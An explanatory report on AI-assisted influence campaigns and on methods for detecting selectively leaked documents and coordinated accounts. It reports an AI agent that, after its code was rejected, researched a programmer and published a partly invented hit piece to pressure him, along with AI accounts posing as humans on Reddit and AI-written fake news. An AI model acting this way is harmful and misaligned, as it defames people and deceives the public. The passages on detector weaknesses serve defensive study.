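Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to the site. Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or reposted two of them. One article quoted Hynes, and several favoured the interests of Novus's clients. Johnston inferred that Novus ran the site.

Novus's website also names Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, as a client. That firm's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). Leading the Future opposes state regulation of AI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of its main donors. Johnston inferred that the super PAC might be using the site to spread its views.

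Public records of the client list and the super PAC's founding show that these organisations knew each other, but not who paid for any article. Johnston introduced his conclusion about the super PAC with "If I'm right", and Landymore, in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, called the links to OpenAI circumstantial. Only about 15% of the articles were about AI, so whoever ran the site was probably serving other interests too.

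According to the newsletter Obsolete, Leading the Future replied that it had not known about the platform until it saw Johnston's article, and that a vendor appeared to have used it "without our knowledge". The super PAC thus conceded that one of its contractors had probably used the site, which Johnston could not have proved from the code. It said it had ended the vendor's engagement, but did not name the vendor or explain what the vendor had used the site for. Its claim of ignorance is weak evidence either way, because a super PAC that had approved the work would also have had reason to deny it.

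OpenAI says it has no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future, has given it no money, and does not direct it. It says Brockman donated in a personal capacity. But Obsolete reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist helped set up the super PAC. It also reports that the head of Build American AI, the super PAC's sister organisation, called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a journalist, which OpenAI denied. None of this shows that anyone at OpenAI knew about the news site.

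Johnston isn't neutral either. He investigates AI companies for a living and says the same political network had targeted him through an anonymous account. But anyone with a browser could have checked the site's code, whereas readers of OpenAI's report can't check the ChatGPT records it describes.

The site had hardly any readers. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) called it a "dismal failure" and noted in August that it had published nothing since the exposure. Its developers had given AI companies' web crawlers permission to read the site and added a file for language models that described it as independent journalism. Visitor counts may therefore understate its reach, because chatbots could have used its articles to answer people who never visited the site.

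### The agent that attacked a programmer

In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it under the project's rule on AI contributions. The agent then researched him and published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of "gatekeeping". The post mixed real information with obvious inventions. Shambaugh believes the agent was trying to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

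The agent was open about being an AI, but it was unclear whether a person had told it to attack Shambaugh. Its operator came forward anonymously about a week later. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* quotes the operator as calling the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator claimed to have sent the agent mostly replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and not to have read the post before it was published. The operator also said that when the agent reported complaints, they only told it to act more professionally. The operator left the agent running for six more days and didn't explain why.

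The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down when right, not to be an "asshole", and not to leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, since it contained none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards.

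He gave three explanations and his odds for each:

| Explanation | Odds | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acted on its own | 75% | It researched and wrote too fast for a person, later apologised, and attacked nobody else | Much of the supporting account comes from an anonymous operator |
| The operator directed or approved the attack | 20% | The operator could send messages throughout and waited six days to come forward | The operator denies it, and the agent's comments say guidance came only afterwards |
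| A human posed as an AI | 5% | Such an attack had not happened before, and people do pose as agents | The account was active for 59 hours without a break |

The 59 hours of activity are strong evidence against a lone human pretending to be an agent. But they are little help in distinguishing between the other two explanations, because the attack took only an hour or two of that time. Shambaugh acknowledged in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* that someone could have been steering the agent for part of the time.

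The operator's denial doesn't help much either, since someone who had ordered the attack would probably deny it too. Shambaugh's preference for the first explanation over the second therefore rests on smaller signs, such as the attack staying online after the agent apologised, which suggests that nobody was supervising it. Someone else could reasonably put the chance of a directed attack well above 20% on the same evidence.

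Shambaugh divides his 75% between two possibilities. The operator may have written a combative personality file, or the agent may have made it more combative by editing it, as its instructions allowed. The operator could not say when the line "Don't stand down" had appeared. Shambaugh thinks both probably played a part.

Even if the agent acted alone, it looks more like an agent that went too far with its assigned job than one campaigning for the freedom of AI systems. Its post objected to a rule against AI contributors, but its own code had just been refused under that rule, and its personality file included an instruction to push back. The incident therefore would not show that the agent had a lasting aim about AI policy.

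The agent's full records might settle the question, but its operator had switched between models from several companies so that no company could see everything the agent did. OpenAI could reconstruct the data-center campaign partly because the campaign's operators had used ChatGPT for so much of their work.

The attack found a larger audience than the Chinese posts or the news site. About a quarter of the people who commented on the dispute took the agent's side, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. They chose to comment, so they may not represent everyone who read about it. The technology site Ars Technica withdrew an article about the affair because it contained AI-fabricated quotes, as 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports.

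### How the cases differ

| | Data-center posts | The Wire by Acutus | MJ Rathbun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent aim | Turn Americans against data centers | Promote various business and political interests, including opposition to AI regulation | Pressure or discredit a programmer who refused its code |
| Material | Real news stories, with comments and cartoons | Existing quotations, interviews and anonymous sources | Research on the programmer, with inventions |
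| Role of AI | Wrote comments, drew cartoons and helped with office work | Wrote articles and contacted sources | Wrote and published the attack, probably unprompted |
| How it came to light | OpenAI's records of what the users typed | A suspicious email, then openly readable code | The agent published openly, and its operator came forward |
| Who was responsible | Probably a private Chinese company | Probably a public relations firm; a super PAC's vendor apparently used the site | An anonymous operator |
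| Main uncertainty | Who ordered the posts | Who paid for which articles | Whether the operator directed the attack |

People clearly directed the data-center posts and probably the news site, although the site's owners let AI do most of the work. The attack on Shambaugh is the only one that an AI system may have started on its own. It is also the least like a covert influence operation, because a single agent posted under its usual name.

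The operators in these cases mostly used material that was already public, and none released a large body of secret documents. Investigators therefore had no hidden archive to compare the material with. We can infer little from these exposures about whether anyone would notice that an agent had picked 400 genuine emails to mislead the public.

Each case came to light through a publicly visible trace, a careless mistake or a company's records. Carelessness may have exposed another campaign in January 2026, when more than a dozen conservative influencers posted suspiciously similar criticisms of a bill to restrict AI chip exports. Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, took the similarities as a hint of coordination.

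### Why nobody can count the rest

We can't tell from these discoveries how many covert campaigns about AI exist. Three exposed campaigns could be most of a total of four, or 1% of 300. To estimate the total, researchers would need to know what share of campaigns are eventually exposed, and they can't work that out from the exposed ones alone.

The exposed campaigns are also likely to be unusually careless. Suppose there are ten careless campaigns, each with a 50% chance of exposure, and 100 careful ones, each with a 1% chance. On average, investigators would find five careless campaigns and one careful one. Someone who studied those six would conclude that most campaigns are careless, although 91% of the 110 campaigns are careful.

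Comparing two separate searches can sometimes give an estimate of the total number of campaigns. If one company found ten campaigns, another found eight, and four were on both lists, the second company caught 40% of the first company's campaigns. If it caught the same share of all campaigns, the total would be about 20. But this only works if the searches are independent and all campaigns are equally easy to find. OpenAI had described the data-center campaign nearly three months before X's announcement, so X may not have found it independently. A campaign that makes mistakes in one place is also more likely to make them in another. Both problems would make the lists overlap too much and the estimate too low.

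The exposed campaigns had few readers, but concluding from this that covert campaigns fail would be just as risky. Linvill thinks X probably suspended the data-center accounts before they could gather a following. If so, accounts that escaped suspension might have done better.

In November 2026, Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* described a network of more than 400 apparently fake accounts that had sided with the chip maker Nvidia on exports to China for about a year. The accounts had posted thousands of times and insulted members of Congress from both parties. Nvidia said it had only recently learned of them and had been unable to find out who was behind them.

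The operators of the data-center campaign also made it easier to find by using an American chatbot. OpenAI called this ironic, since it had reported in February that China's strategy for such operations favours Chinese models run on the operators' own computers. If they had used one of those, OpenAI would have had no requests to read. X had suspended the accounts after only a few posts each but did not tell the public about them until August.

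## Can the documents show that they were selected?

A reporter who receives the 400 emails in the invented case has only the emails to examine, with no platform records or careless website code. She has good tools for checking whether the emails are genuine and some for finding whether anything is missing, but very few for working out whether someone left it out to mislead her.

### Checking that documents are genuine

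Many emails carry a hidden signature that the sending mail server adds under DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail). The server computes it from the message's text and some of its headers, such as the sender and date, using a private key that only the server's owner holds. The owner publishes a matching public key, which lets anyone check that the signed parts haven't been changed. Engineers designed DKIM to fight spam and forged senders, but it also lets strangers authenticate stolen mail. After WikiLeaks published the Democrats' emails in 2016, outsiders used signatures from Google's servers to confirm some of them, including some that people had disowned.

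A valid signature shows that the message left that server in its present form, but an intruder could have sent it from a stolen account. A missing signature proves little, because some systems don't sign mail between colleagues. Old messages are harder to check because mail systems change their keys from time to time. *The DKIM Public Key Archive*, an account of a project to collect old keys, explains that the new public key overwrites the old one.

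Files also contain metadata, such as the author's name, the creation date and the software used. If these details don't fit the document's claimed origin, that is a reason to look closer, but anyone can edit them, so a match is only weak reassurance.

Bloomberg News (2025) used signatures, metadata and outside sources to check whether thousands of Jeffrey Epstein's emails were genuine. *How Bloomberg reported on the Epstein emails* (Roush, 2025) quotes the reporters as saying they also interviewed people involved. Bloomberg strongly authenticated some of the emails and found no meaningful sign of fakery. It also found evidence that someone had deleted other emails, so the collection could be genuine and still incomplete.

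### The tainted leaks

The most reliable way to detect a forgery is to compare the leaked document with the original. Hulcoop and colleagues at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group, did this with documents stolen from David Satter, a journalist Russia had banned in 2013.

On October 7, 2016, Satter typed his password into a fake Google page. Fifteen days later CyberBerkut, a self-described pro-Russian hacktivist group, posted several of his documents. Most showed no sign of tampering, but a report on an investigative project at Radio Liberty, a broadcaster funded by the US government, differed greatly from the original, which Satter gave to the researchers.

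The original listed 14 articles and the leaked version listed 24. The forger also removed mentions of Radio Liberty, so that one broadcaster's project looked like a secret campaign across many news outlets. The added articles dealt mainly with corruption around Vladimir Putin, and the forger repeatedly added work by the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russian state media then presented the document as evidence that the CIA was trying to start a revolution.

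Almost all the added articles were real, so a reporter who looked up each one would probably have trusted the document more. CyberBerkut posted it as screenshots, which carry none of the original file's metadata.

A second leak exposed another of the group's forgeries. In November 2015 CyberBerkut had published altered papers from the Open Society Foundations, a grant-making organisation, to suggest that it funded Navalny's anti-corruption foundation. DCLeaks, the Russian front that also approached American reporters, later published some of the same papers without the changes. The magazine Foreign Policy noticed the differences, and technical staff at the Open Society Foundations gave Citizen Lab the originals. The forger had also mistakenly entered a dollar amount in the date column.

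Hulcoop and colleagues point out that the person a forgery harms may not have the original. Navalny could deny receiving money, but only Satter and the Open Society Foundations could show the original text of their documents. People whose files have been stolen may also be unwilling or forbidden to publish more of them.

Spot checks are weak without the originals. If someone had rewritten four of the 400 emails, a reporter who picked 20 at random would have a 19% chance of picking at least one of the four, and would still have to recognise it as altered.

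### Signs that something is missing

Serial numbers can reveal missing documents because someone assigned them before anyone chose what to publish. *Justice Department withheld and removed some Epstein files related to Trump* (NPR, February 2026) compared three sets of serial numbers in the Epstein files with the government's own logs. The logs showed that the FBI had interviewed one woman four times, but the public database contained a summary of only the first interview. An evidence list from a related trial included 15 documents about her, seven of which were public. NPR concluded that 53 pages were missing.

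The woman had accused Donald Trump of sexually abusing her when she was a minor. Nobody has corroborated the accusation, and the White House told NPR he had been "totally exonerated". The Justice Department at first repeated its general reasons for withholding pages. Nine days after NPR's report, the department published the other three summaries, 16 pages in total, and said they had been "incorrectly coded as duplicative", according to OPB's *Justice Department publishes missing Epstein files involving uncorroborated claim about Trump* (2026). NPR (2026) counted 37 pages still missing.

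The serial numbers correctly indicated that the missing pages existed, but not why they were missing. The department's loose rules on duplicates make a mistake plausible, but the one summary it had published did not mention Trump. However, reporters had gone looking for gaps around Trump's name, so someone would have to check whether reviewers made the same mistake as often in files about people who were not famous.

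Investigators' correspondence can also give clues to the size of an archive. Mediaite's *DOJ May Have Only Released 2% of Epstein Cache* reports that Britain's Channel 4 News saw emails in which investigators discussed up to 50 terabytes of seized data. The 2% in the headline is a poor guide to how many relevant documents are missing, because a few hours of video can take up more space than a million pages of text.

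Although leaked emails seldom have serial numbers, replies can show that messages are missing from a release, because a reply usually contains an identifier for the message it answers, and often the text too. Dates can also reveal gaps. If a manager sends about 30 emails every working day but none in the two weeks before a bill appears, she may have been on holiday, or some of her mail may be missing. These methods work best on a release that seems to include a whole mailbox. They are less useful when someone has picked 400 emails from 200,000, because nearly all the messages are missing anyway.

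A second copy of a leak can help show whether messages are missing from the first. Distributed Denial of Secrets, a group that archives leaked data, received about 18,700 Epstein emails in a collection similar to Bloomberg's. According to the description on beSpacific, the group's copy stops in December 2021, while Bloomberg identified some emails from 2022. Someone with access to both could list every message that appears in only one. But if Epstein or anyone else deleted a message before either copy existed, neither would contain it.

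### A history of Nazi-hunting

Comparing copies is most useful when one of them is complete. In 1999, the US attorney general commissioned a history of the Justice Department office that hunted Nazi war criminals living in the United States. The 600-page report includes cases in which American officials had helped these criminals, according to JURIST's *Leaked DOJ report reveals Nazi ‘safe havens’ in US* (2010).

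The department finished the history in 2006 but kept it secret. The National Security Archive (2010), a research group that campaigns against government secrecy, requested a copy in November 2009. The department refused, calling the history a draft. After the group sued in May 2010, the department released a version with deletions on dozens of pages. That November, former officials leaked the whole text to The New York Times.

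The Archive published key pages from the two versions side by side. The deletions included opinions that Congresswoman Liz Holtzman had already expressed in public. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Good Leak* concluded that the department had violated the freedom of information law. Both organisations favour openness, and the Archive was involved in a lawsuit at the time, but anyone could check the comparison because both versions were online.

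The comparison showed what the department had removed, but not why. Deleting an opinion that was already public protected no secret, so the department seems to have been applying a broad rule about drafts. But an official who wanted to prevent embarrassment could have used the same rule.

Selection was easier to detect here than in most leaks. The censored version had visible blank spaces, and the lawsuit produced an index of the withheld pages with a legal justification for each. Readers of the 400 emails would have no blank spaces or index to alert them to missing material.

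### A test for uneven gaps

Now suppose someone releases thousands of emails from the company's server, and these refer to 800 earlier messages. A reporter sorts the 800 by subject and checks how many of them are in the release:

| Subject | Messages referred to | Present in the release | Share present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of unsupervised agents | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Everything else | 600 | 420 | 70% |

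If messages had gone missing regardless of subject, the two shares should be about equal. Overall, 480 of the 800 messages are present, or 60%. The pooled standard error, which measures how much the difference between the shares would typically vary by chance, is √(0.6 × 0.4 × (1/200 + 1/600)), or 0.04. The difference is 0.40, or ten standard errors, which chance would almost never produce.

This calculation treats each message as independent, but whole email conversations often go missing together. If messages stay or disappear in groups of ten, the reporter effectively has only 80 observations. The standard error rises to about 0.13, so the difference is only about three standard errors. A gap that large would still occur by chance less than twice in a thousand tries. But if the reporter had tested 100 unrelated subjects and reported only the largest gap, she would have had about a one-in-seven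 chance of finding one this large by luck.

Even a real difference doesn't show an intent to mislead. The releaser may have withheld the safety messages because they named customers or because a court had sealed them. The engineers' department may also have deleted old mail automatically, or lost some when it changed systems.

The reporter could test some of these explanations by comparing messages about the same subject. Suppose quotations in later emails show that, of the 200 safety messages, at least 50 supported the licensing law and 50 opposed it. If the documents include 25 of those opposing messages but only five of the supporting ones, customers' privacy is a poor explanation, since it should affect both sides about equally. Automatic deletion could still explain the pattern if the engineers wrote most of the supporting messages.

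The test also misses any message that nobody answered or quoted in the released emails. If the engineers defended the law only among themselves, the managers' emails might contain no trace of that discussion.

### Can software spot an omission?

Researchers have built software to detect omissions in news stories, using other outlets' coverage in place of the archive. Jaradat, Zhang and Li (2024), in *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting*, collected articles on 82 events from 41 news sources. People judged how important individual statements were, and the researchers trained models to do the same. The software counted a story as cherry-picked if it left out an important statement that other outlets had reported.

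The best model judged importance correctly 89.7% of the time when it could also read 500 words of another article on the event. A smaller model without another article scored 61.9%, about the same as it would have scored by labelling every statement "very important", since people had given that label to 64% of the examples.

These figures measure judgments of importance, which are only one step in detecting cherry-picking. When Jaradat and colleagues ran the whole procedure on 2,453 other events, outlets' scores correlated only weakly with two sets of ratings of their political bias, at 0.28 and 0.32. Neither correlation was statistically significant. Bias ratings also cover things like loaded language, so even a perfect detector of cherry-picking would not match them exactly.

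In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a full article and asked whether its headline and picture left out something that changed the story's meaning. The best general-purpose model they tested judged 86% of 1,000 examples correctly but missed 24% of the misleading ones. A much smaller version missed 58%. The researchers kept only examples on which two other AI models had agreed, so ordinary headlines are probably harder to judge.

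Software that reads only the text itself has less evidence to use. *MABPD* (Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues, 2026) used three AI agents to analyse news sentences for bias and debate the unclear cases. The system's F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 83.4%. But its debate rules may make omissions hard to catch, because the system disregards an agent's claim of bias unless the agent quotes words from the text, and omitted information can't be quoted.

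Models can also overlook omissions when they have the full source. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham et al., 2026) tested AI judges on notes from medical consultations. The judges had the transcript and were supposed to score a flawed note below an otherwise identical good one. They scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 (0.5 is chance) when it was an omission. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava et al., 2025) gave models an original document and a copy with lines removed, and asked them to name the missing lines. The best model scored about 70% on this task, which an ordinary file-comparison program can do perfectly.

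Fox and colleagues got better results by having a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The more sensitive of their two versions still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, with false alarms on 6.2%. A reporter could use the same method by listing what she would expect the full archive to contain, such as the engineers' opinions, and searching the release for each item. She could ask the company about anything missing, but her list is only a guess about what the archive holds.

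She should also expect honest sources to leave things out. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) found that false stories more often left out comparisons and dissenting voices, while genuine news more often left out complexity. The missing engineers are dissenting voices, but an honest source trying to expose the managers' lobbying might have left them out too.

### Language models and redacted text

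Officials already use AI to decide what to release. *AI and Declassification* (Klein, 2024) reports that the US State Department trained models on its reviewers' past decisions and had used them on more than 450,000 cables. If those reviewers had tended to withhold embarrassing material, the models could reproduce that pattern without anyone now at the department intending it. The department could test for this by giving the models pairs of cables that differ only in whom they embarrass.

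Klein, who used to chair a US government privacy board, warns that foreign governments could use language models to guess what redactions hide. The models could draw on the surrounding sentences and the size of each black box, which can reveal how many characters it covers. Pairs of redacted and complete documents, like the two versions of the Nazi-hunting history, would be especially useful for training such models.

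Klein does not report how often such guesses would be right. A model tends to predict text that resembles its training data, so it is probably least reliable when the hidden words are surprising, which is when readers most want to know them. A plausible guess would also be poor evidence that an official had hidden something improper. When a releaser withholds an entire email, a model has no surrounding sentences or blacked-out space to work from.

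Canadian oversight bodies give readers a more dependable clue by replacing secret passages with short descriptions in brackets, so readers learn what kind of information is missing but not how long the passage was. A leaker could similarly list the kinds of documents withheld and the reasons, although readers would have to trust the list.

### Who could describe the archive?

The 400 emails would pass every check of authenticity, but their contents alone may not reveal that anyone selected them, because a sender with enough documents can choose a set that looks like a fair sample. As Gao notes, it is easier to verify that data are real than that they are complete. If a small, complete archive and a heavily trimmed large one were equally likely to produce these 400 emails, the likelihood ratio is one, and no test of the emails alone can show which archive they came from. The reporter needs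 information from someone who knows what else was on the server.

The company could most easily provide evidence that the leaked emails were selected. Suppose 1,000 messages on its server concern the law, and 500 of them defend it. An outside auditor who read 100 of the 1,000 at random would find about 50 defending the law, while the leak contains none. At two minutes a message, this would take less than four hours, and the company could publish the result without publishing any emails. But it would have to let an outsider read its private correspondence, pay lawyers to arrange the audit, and risk the auditor finding something worse. The auditor would also need a copy of the server from which the company could not have deleted messages beforehand.

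The audit would show that the selection was slanted, but the motive would remain uncertain, because the press officer's careless instruction could have produced the same selection.

The engineers could also tell a reporter that their messages exist. They might lose their jobs for it, and whistleblower law might not protect them, since they would be revealing their own opinions rather than a breach of the law. The company's mail provider may have records of how many messages each account sent and when, but handing these over without a court order could break its contract and drive customers away.

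Courts and legislators can sometimes force access to an archive. Robert Garcia, the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, read unredacted evidence logs at the Justice Department and said they confirmed that FBI interviews were missing from the Epstein files. But legal routes can be slow, and in the invented case parliament votes in six days. The National Security Archive waited a year for the Nazi-hunting history and got the full text only because someone leaked it.

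The reporter could ask the source of the 400 emails how it searched the server, how many messages it found and what it held back. A source that had slanted the selection would have a reason to refuse or lie, but an honest one might also refuse for fear that the details would identify it. She could also ask for every message containing a word she chose, which would be harder to prepare for. But the source could leave messages out of those results too, and asking it to take more documents might expose her newspaper to prosecution.

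## Can the way a release spreads give it away?

Even if the 400 emails cannot show that someone picked them to mislead, the accounts sharing them might show that someone is promoting them. Researchers have built many tools for finding accounts that secretly work together, mostly by looking for accounts that behave too much alike.

### Linking accounts that behave alike

People who act independently usually differ in what they post and when. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) calls this assumption central to detection and notes that examining accounts one at a time can miss a group acting together.

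*Setting the clock* (2026) describes the usual procedure. An investigator picks a set of accounts, such as everyone who posted about the licensing law, and links each pair that did the same things. She drops the weak links, then runs a program that looks for clusters of closely linked accounts. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) compares several rules for linking accounts. One links accounts that used the same series of hashtags on the same day, and another links accounts that used the same hashtag within five minutes. A longer time window catches slower campaigns but also links more unrelated accounts.

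Busy accounts and popular stories create false links, because two people who each repost hundreds of stories a week will have many in common by coincidence. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by reassigning the items at random many times, while keeping each account's activity and each item's popularity roughly the same, and counting how often two accounts end up as similar as they really are. In a Cuban campaign, two pairs of accounts used hashtags about equally similarly. Chance would produce that much similarity less than 1% of the time for the quieter pair, but more than 90% of the time for the busier one.

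They tested the method on nine campaigns that a platform had attributed to governments. Given one campaign account and one ordinary account, the best version ranked the campaign account as more suspicious about 75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The results ranged from almost 100% for a Venezuelan campaign to 34% for an Iranian one, in which the ordinary accounts looked more coordinated than the fake ones. These scores leave out about half of the campaign accounts because they had fewer than ten posts of the relevant kind, too few to analyse.

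A group can also be too small to find. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, give each pair of accounts a score that averages zero if the two act independently and rises as their timing becomes harder to explain by chance. For a small group of k accounts hidden among n, no test is reliable unless the average score within the group is at least about √(2 ln(n/k)/(k − 1)). Among 10,000 accounts, this threshold is 0.3 for a group of 100 and 1.2 for a group of ten, so the evidence from each pair must be four times as strong in the smaller group. Combining four independent kinds of evidence of equal strength would halve the threshold.

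When Iannucci and colleagues searched the records of 26 real campaigns, their programs nearly always found some group that acted together more than chance would explain, even when that group was not the campaign. A tight cluster is therefore weak evidence that anyone organised it. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* that genuine users also act in similar ways without a plan when they share a meme or react to the news.

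### One method from start to finish

In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) judge each account separately, by what it does rather than what it writes. They use the account's public history on Reddit, where users start discussion threads and comment on them. In 2018 Reddit named 944 suspicious accounts that it linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran influence campaigns. Only 147 had any visible activity, and 99 had enough to study. The researchers compared these 99 "trolls" with 11,965 ordinary accounts active between 2015 and 2018.

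They first turn each history into a chain of situations and actions. Each situation is one of 12, such as having just received a reply that disagrees. The six possible actions are starting a thread, commenting on a thread's opening post, waiting for a reply, and agreeing, disagreeing or being neutral in a reply to another user. They use a language model to identify which replies agree.

Next, they work out how the user tends to act in each situation. If a user received 20 disagreeing replies and started a new thread after 12 of them, the number for that situation and action is 0.6. Twelve situations and six actions give 72 numbers, which make up the user's "policy". In the version that scored best, one program learned to imitate the user while a second tried to tell the imitation from the real behaviour. The researchers took the 72 numbers from the imitator.

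A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, then uses the 72 numbers to label the account as a troll or an ordinary user. The researchers trained and tested it on the 99 trolls and 99 ordinary accounts with histories of similar length, keeping the test accounts out of the training data. They repeated this 25 times with different ordinary accounts.

The behavioural method's median F1 score, averaged over trolls and ordinary users, was 94.9%, compared with 91.2% for a classifier that read the accounts' posts. The gap was much wider after an account's first three actions, when the simplest version of the behavioural method scored 91.4% and the text classifier 74.2%. Trolls often began by opening several threads in quick succession, while newcomers more commonly start by replying to someone. In the largest group of trolls, starting threads typically made up 85% of their actions,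 compared with about 5% for ordinary users.

The method consistently missed three of the 99 accounts, which behaved much more like ordinary users. Reddit may have listed them by mistake, or they may have been cover accounts that the trolls used for normal conversation. A bigger limitation is that the classifier was trained on how one organisation's staff used one website about a decade ago. AI agents doing a different job would probably behave differently, and researchers would need confirmed examples of those agents to train a new classifier.

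### Why most alarms would be false

Half of the accounts in each test were trolls, which makes the method look more useful than it would be on a real website. After ten actions, the imitation version caught 88.8% of the trolls and wrongly flagged 211 of 2,475 ordinary histories, or 8.5%. At those rates, running it on all 12,064 accounts in the study would flag about 88 trolls and 1,020 ordinary users, so only 8% of the flagged accounts would be trolls.

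Leaks that an AI system secretly drives are probably rarer still. Suppose they make up one in 1,000 releases, and a test catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 releases, it would flag 90 of the 100 that were AI-driven and 4,995 of the 99,900 that were not, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

The test itself is quite good, with a likelihood ratio of 18 (90% divided by 5%). But the odds started at 1 to 999, and multiplying them by 18 still leaves them at about 1 to 55. The result depends heavily on how common such releases are:

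| Share of releases that are AI-driven | Correct alarms per 100,000 releases | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, because nobody can count the covert campaigns that investigators have missed. Test data can also give the wrong impression of how reliable alarms are. *Network-informed Prompt Engineering against Organized Astroturf Campaigns under Extreme Class Imbalance* (2025) uses data in which 9.7% of the examples are campaigns. That is an extreme imbalance by the standards of machine learning, but about two thirds of the alarms from the test above would be correct on such data.

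If one release in 1,000 is AI-driven, the test could wrongly flag only about 0.09% of the others for half of its alarms to be right. Adding a second test as good as the current one would also help. If the two made their mistakes independently, about a quarter of the releases that both flagged would be AI-driven, though in practice a very popular story might trigger false alarms in both.

An alarm can still be a good reason to look more closely, since it narrows 100,000 releases to about 5,000, but it is far too little evidence for announcing that an AI system was behind a particular leak.

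### When AI writes the posts

Many older detectors look for accounts that copy and paste, but a language model can word every message differently. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured how much this matters by adding AI-written campaigns to real data from 195 channels on Telegram, a messaging app where channels broadcast publicly to subscribers. The data covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran in 2025. The campaigns spread invented stories, and the researchers knew exactly which channels a detector should find because they had created the campaigns themselves.

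Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posts each worked only when a campaign left that particular kind of trace. A detector that compared the meaning of messages did much better, and found every busy campaign even when half of the campaign's channels posted in Russian and half in English. When a campaign was quiet, though, on average no more than one of the ten channels the detector ranked as most suspicious belonged to it.

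When set to catch 80% of the channels in one quiet campaign, this detector also wrongly flagged about 17% of ordinary channels. These errors included 30% of the channels that promoted alternative views of geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Some of these groups were small, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but channels that relay the same news agencies do resemble each other. A platform that acted on these flags would have punished some political communities far more than others.

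In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) expect detection to get harder. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. Such a swarm might be varied enough to pass for a crowd of real people. Detectors could also mistake a real protest movement for a swarm, because thousands of people may suddenly start posting about the same thing.

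They want platforms to monitor continuously for coordination that is unlikely to be chance, with public audits of the results, and to let users label or hide posts that probably come from swarms. They also propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, non-governmental organisations and international institutions that would pool evidence. Stronger proof that a real person is behind an account would make mass manipulation more expensive, but they warn that requiring real names would endanger whistleblowers and dissidents.

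The audits seem the most valuable of these proposals, because they could show how often a detector flags genuine users. Labels on individual posts are riskier, because if only one post in 1,000 came from a swarm and the detector were no better than the test above, about 98% of the labels would be wrong.

### Simulated campaigns and real ones

Much of the research on swarms uses simulations. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) built an artificial social network of 10,000 simulated civilians and ran it with and without 1,000 AI operators carrying out a ten-phase campaign. Across 13 matched pairs of runs, the operators raised support for eating insects and trust in Russia by 0.13 points each on a scale from 0 to 10. In separate runs, they lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34 points.

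Olejnik and colleagues emphasise that these figures do not estimate how much real people's views would change. An AI judge rated how persuasive each post was, and a formula multiplied that rating by factors such as the reader's trust in the source. The researchers chose the formula, so they partly decided in advance how posts would change beliefs. The simulation is more useful for practising detection, because it records everything each operator did.

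*TeleTwin* shows a problem with that use as well. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also put campaigns into a simulated version of Telegram, where every detector failed, including the one that had easily found busy campaigns in the real data. The simulated ordinary channels all ran on the same language model, which made them about 40 times as similar to each other as real channels are, so the whole network looked like one campaign to that detector.

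Real cases are much scarcer. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence campaigns at scale. It describes four levels of AI involvement: people using AI to write posts, fake personas that people direct, agents that adapt a campaign as it goes, and swarms that revise their own goals. The Chinese posts about data centers belong at or near the lowest level. The researchers see a more immediate risk that real people will spread AI-made material from their own accounts, which would pass any check for fake identities.

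The best-documented case of undisclosed AI accounts in a live forum was an experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich. Between November 2024 and March 2025, their AI accounts argued with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where users invite others to change their minds. The researchers told the moderators about it after it had ended. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that Reddit later allowed the moderators to release. In 43% of them, the AI claimed an identity or personal experience. The AI accounts appealed to authority, disagreed and relied on outside sources more than people arguing on the same forum did.

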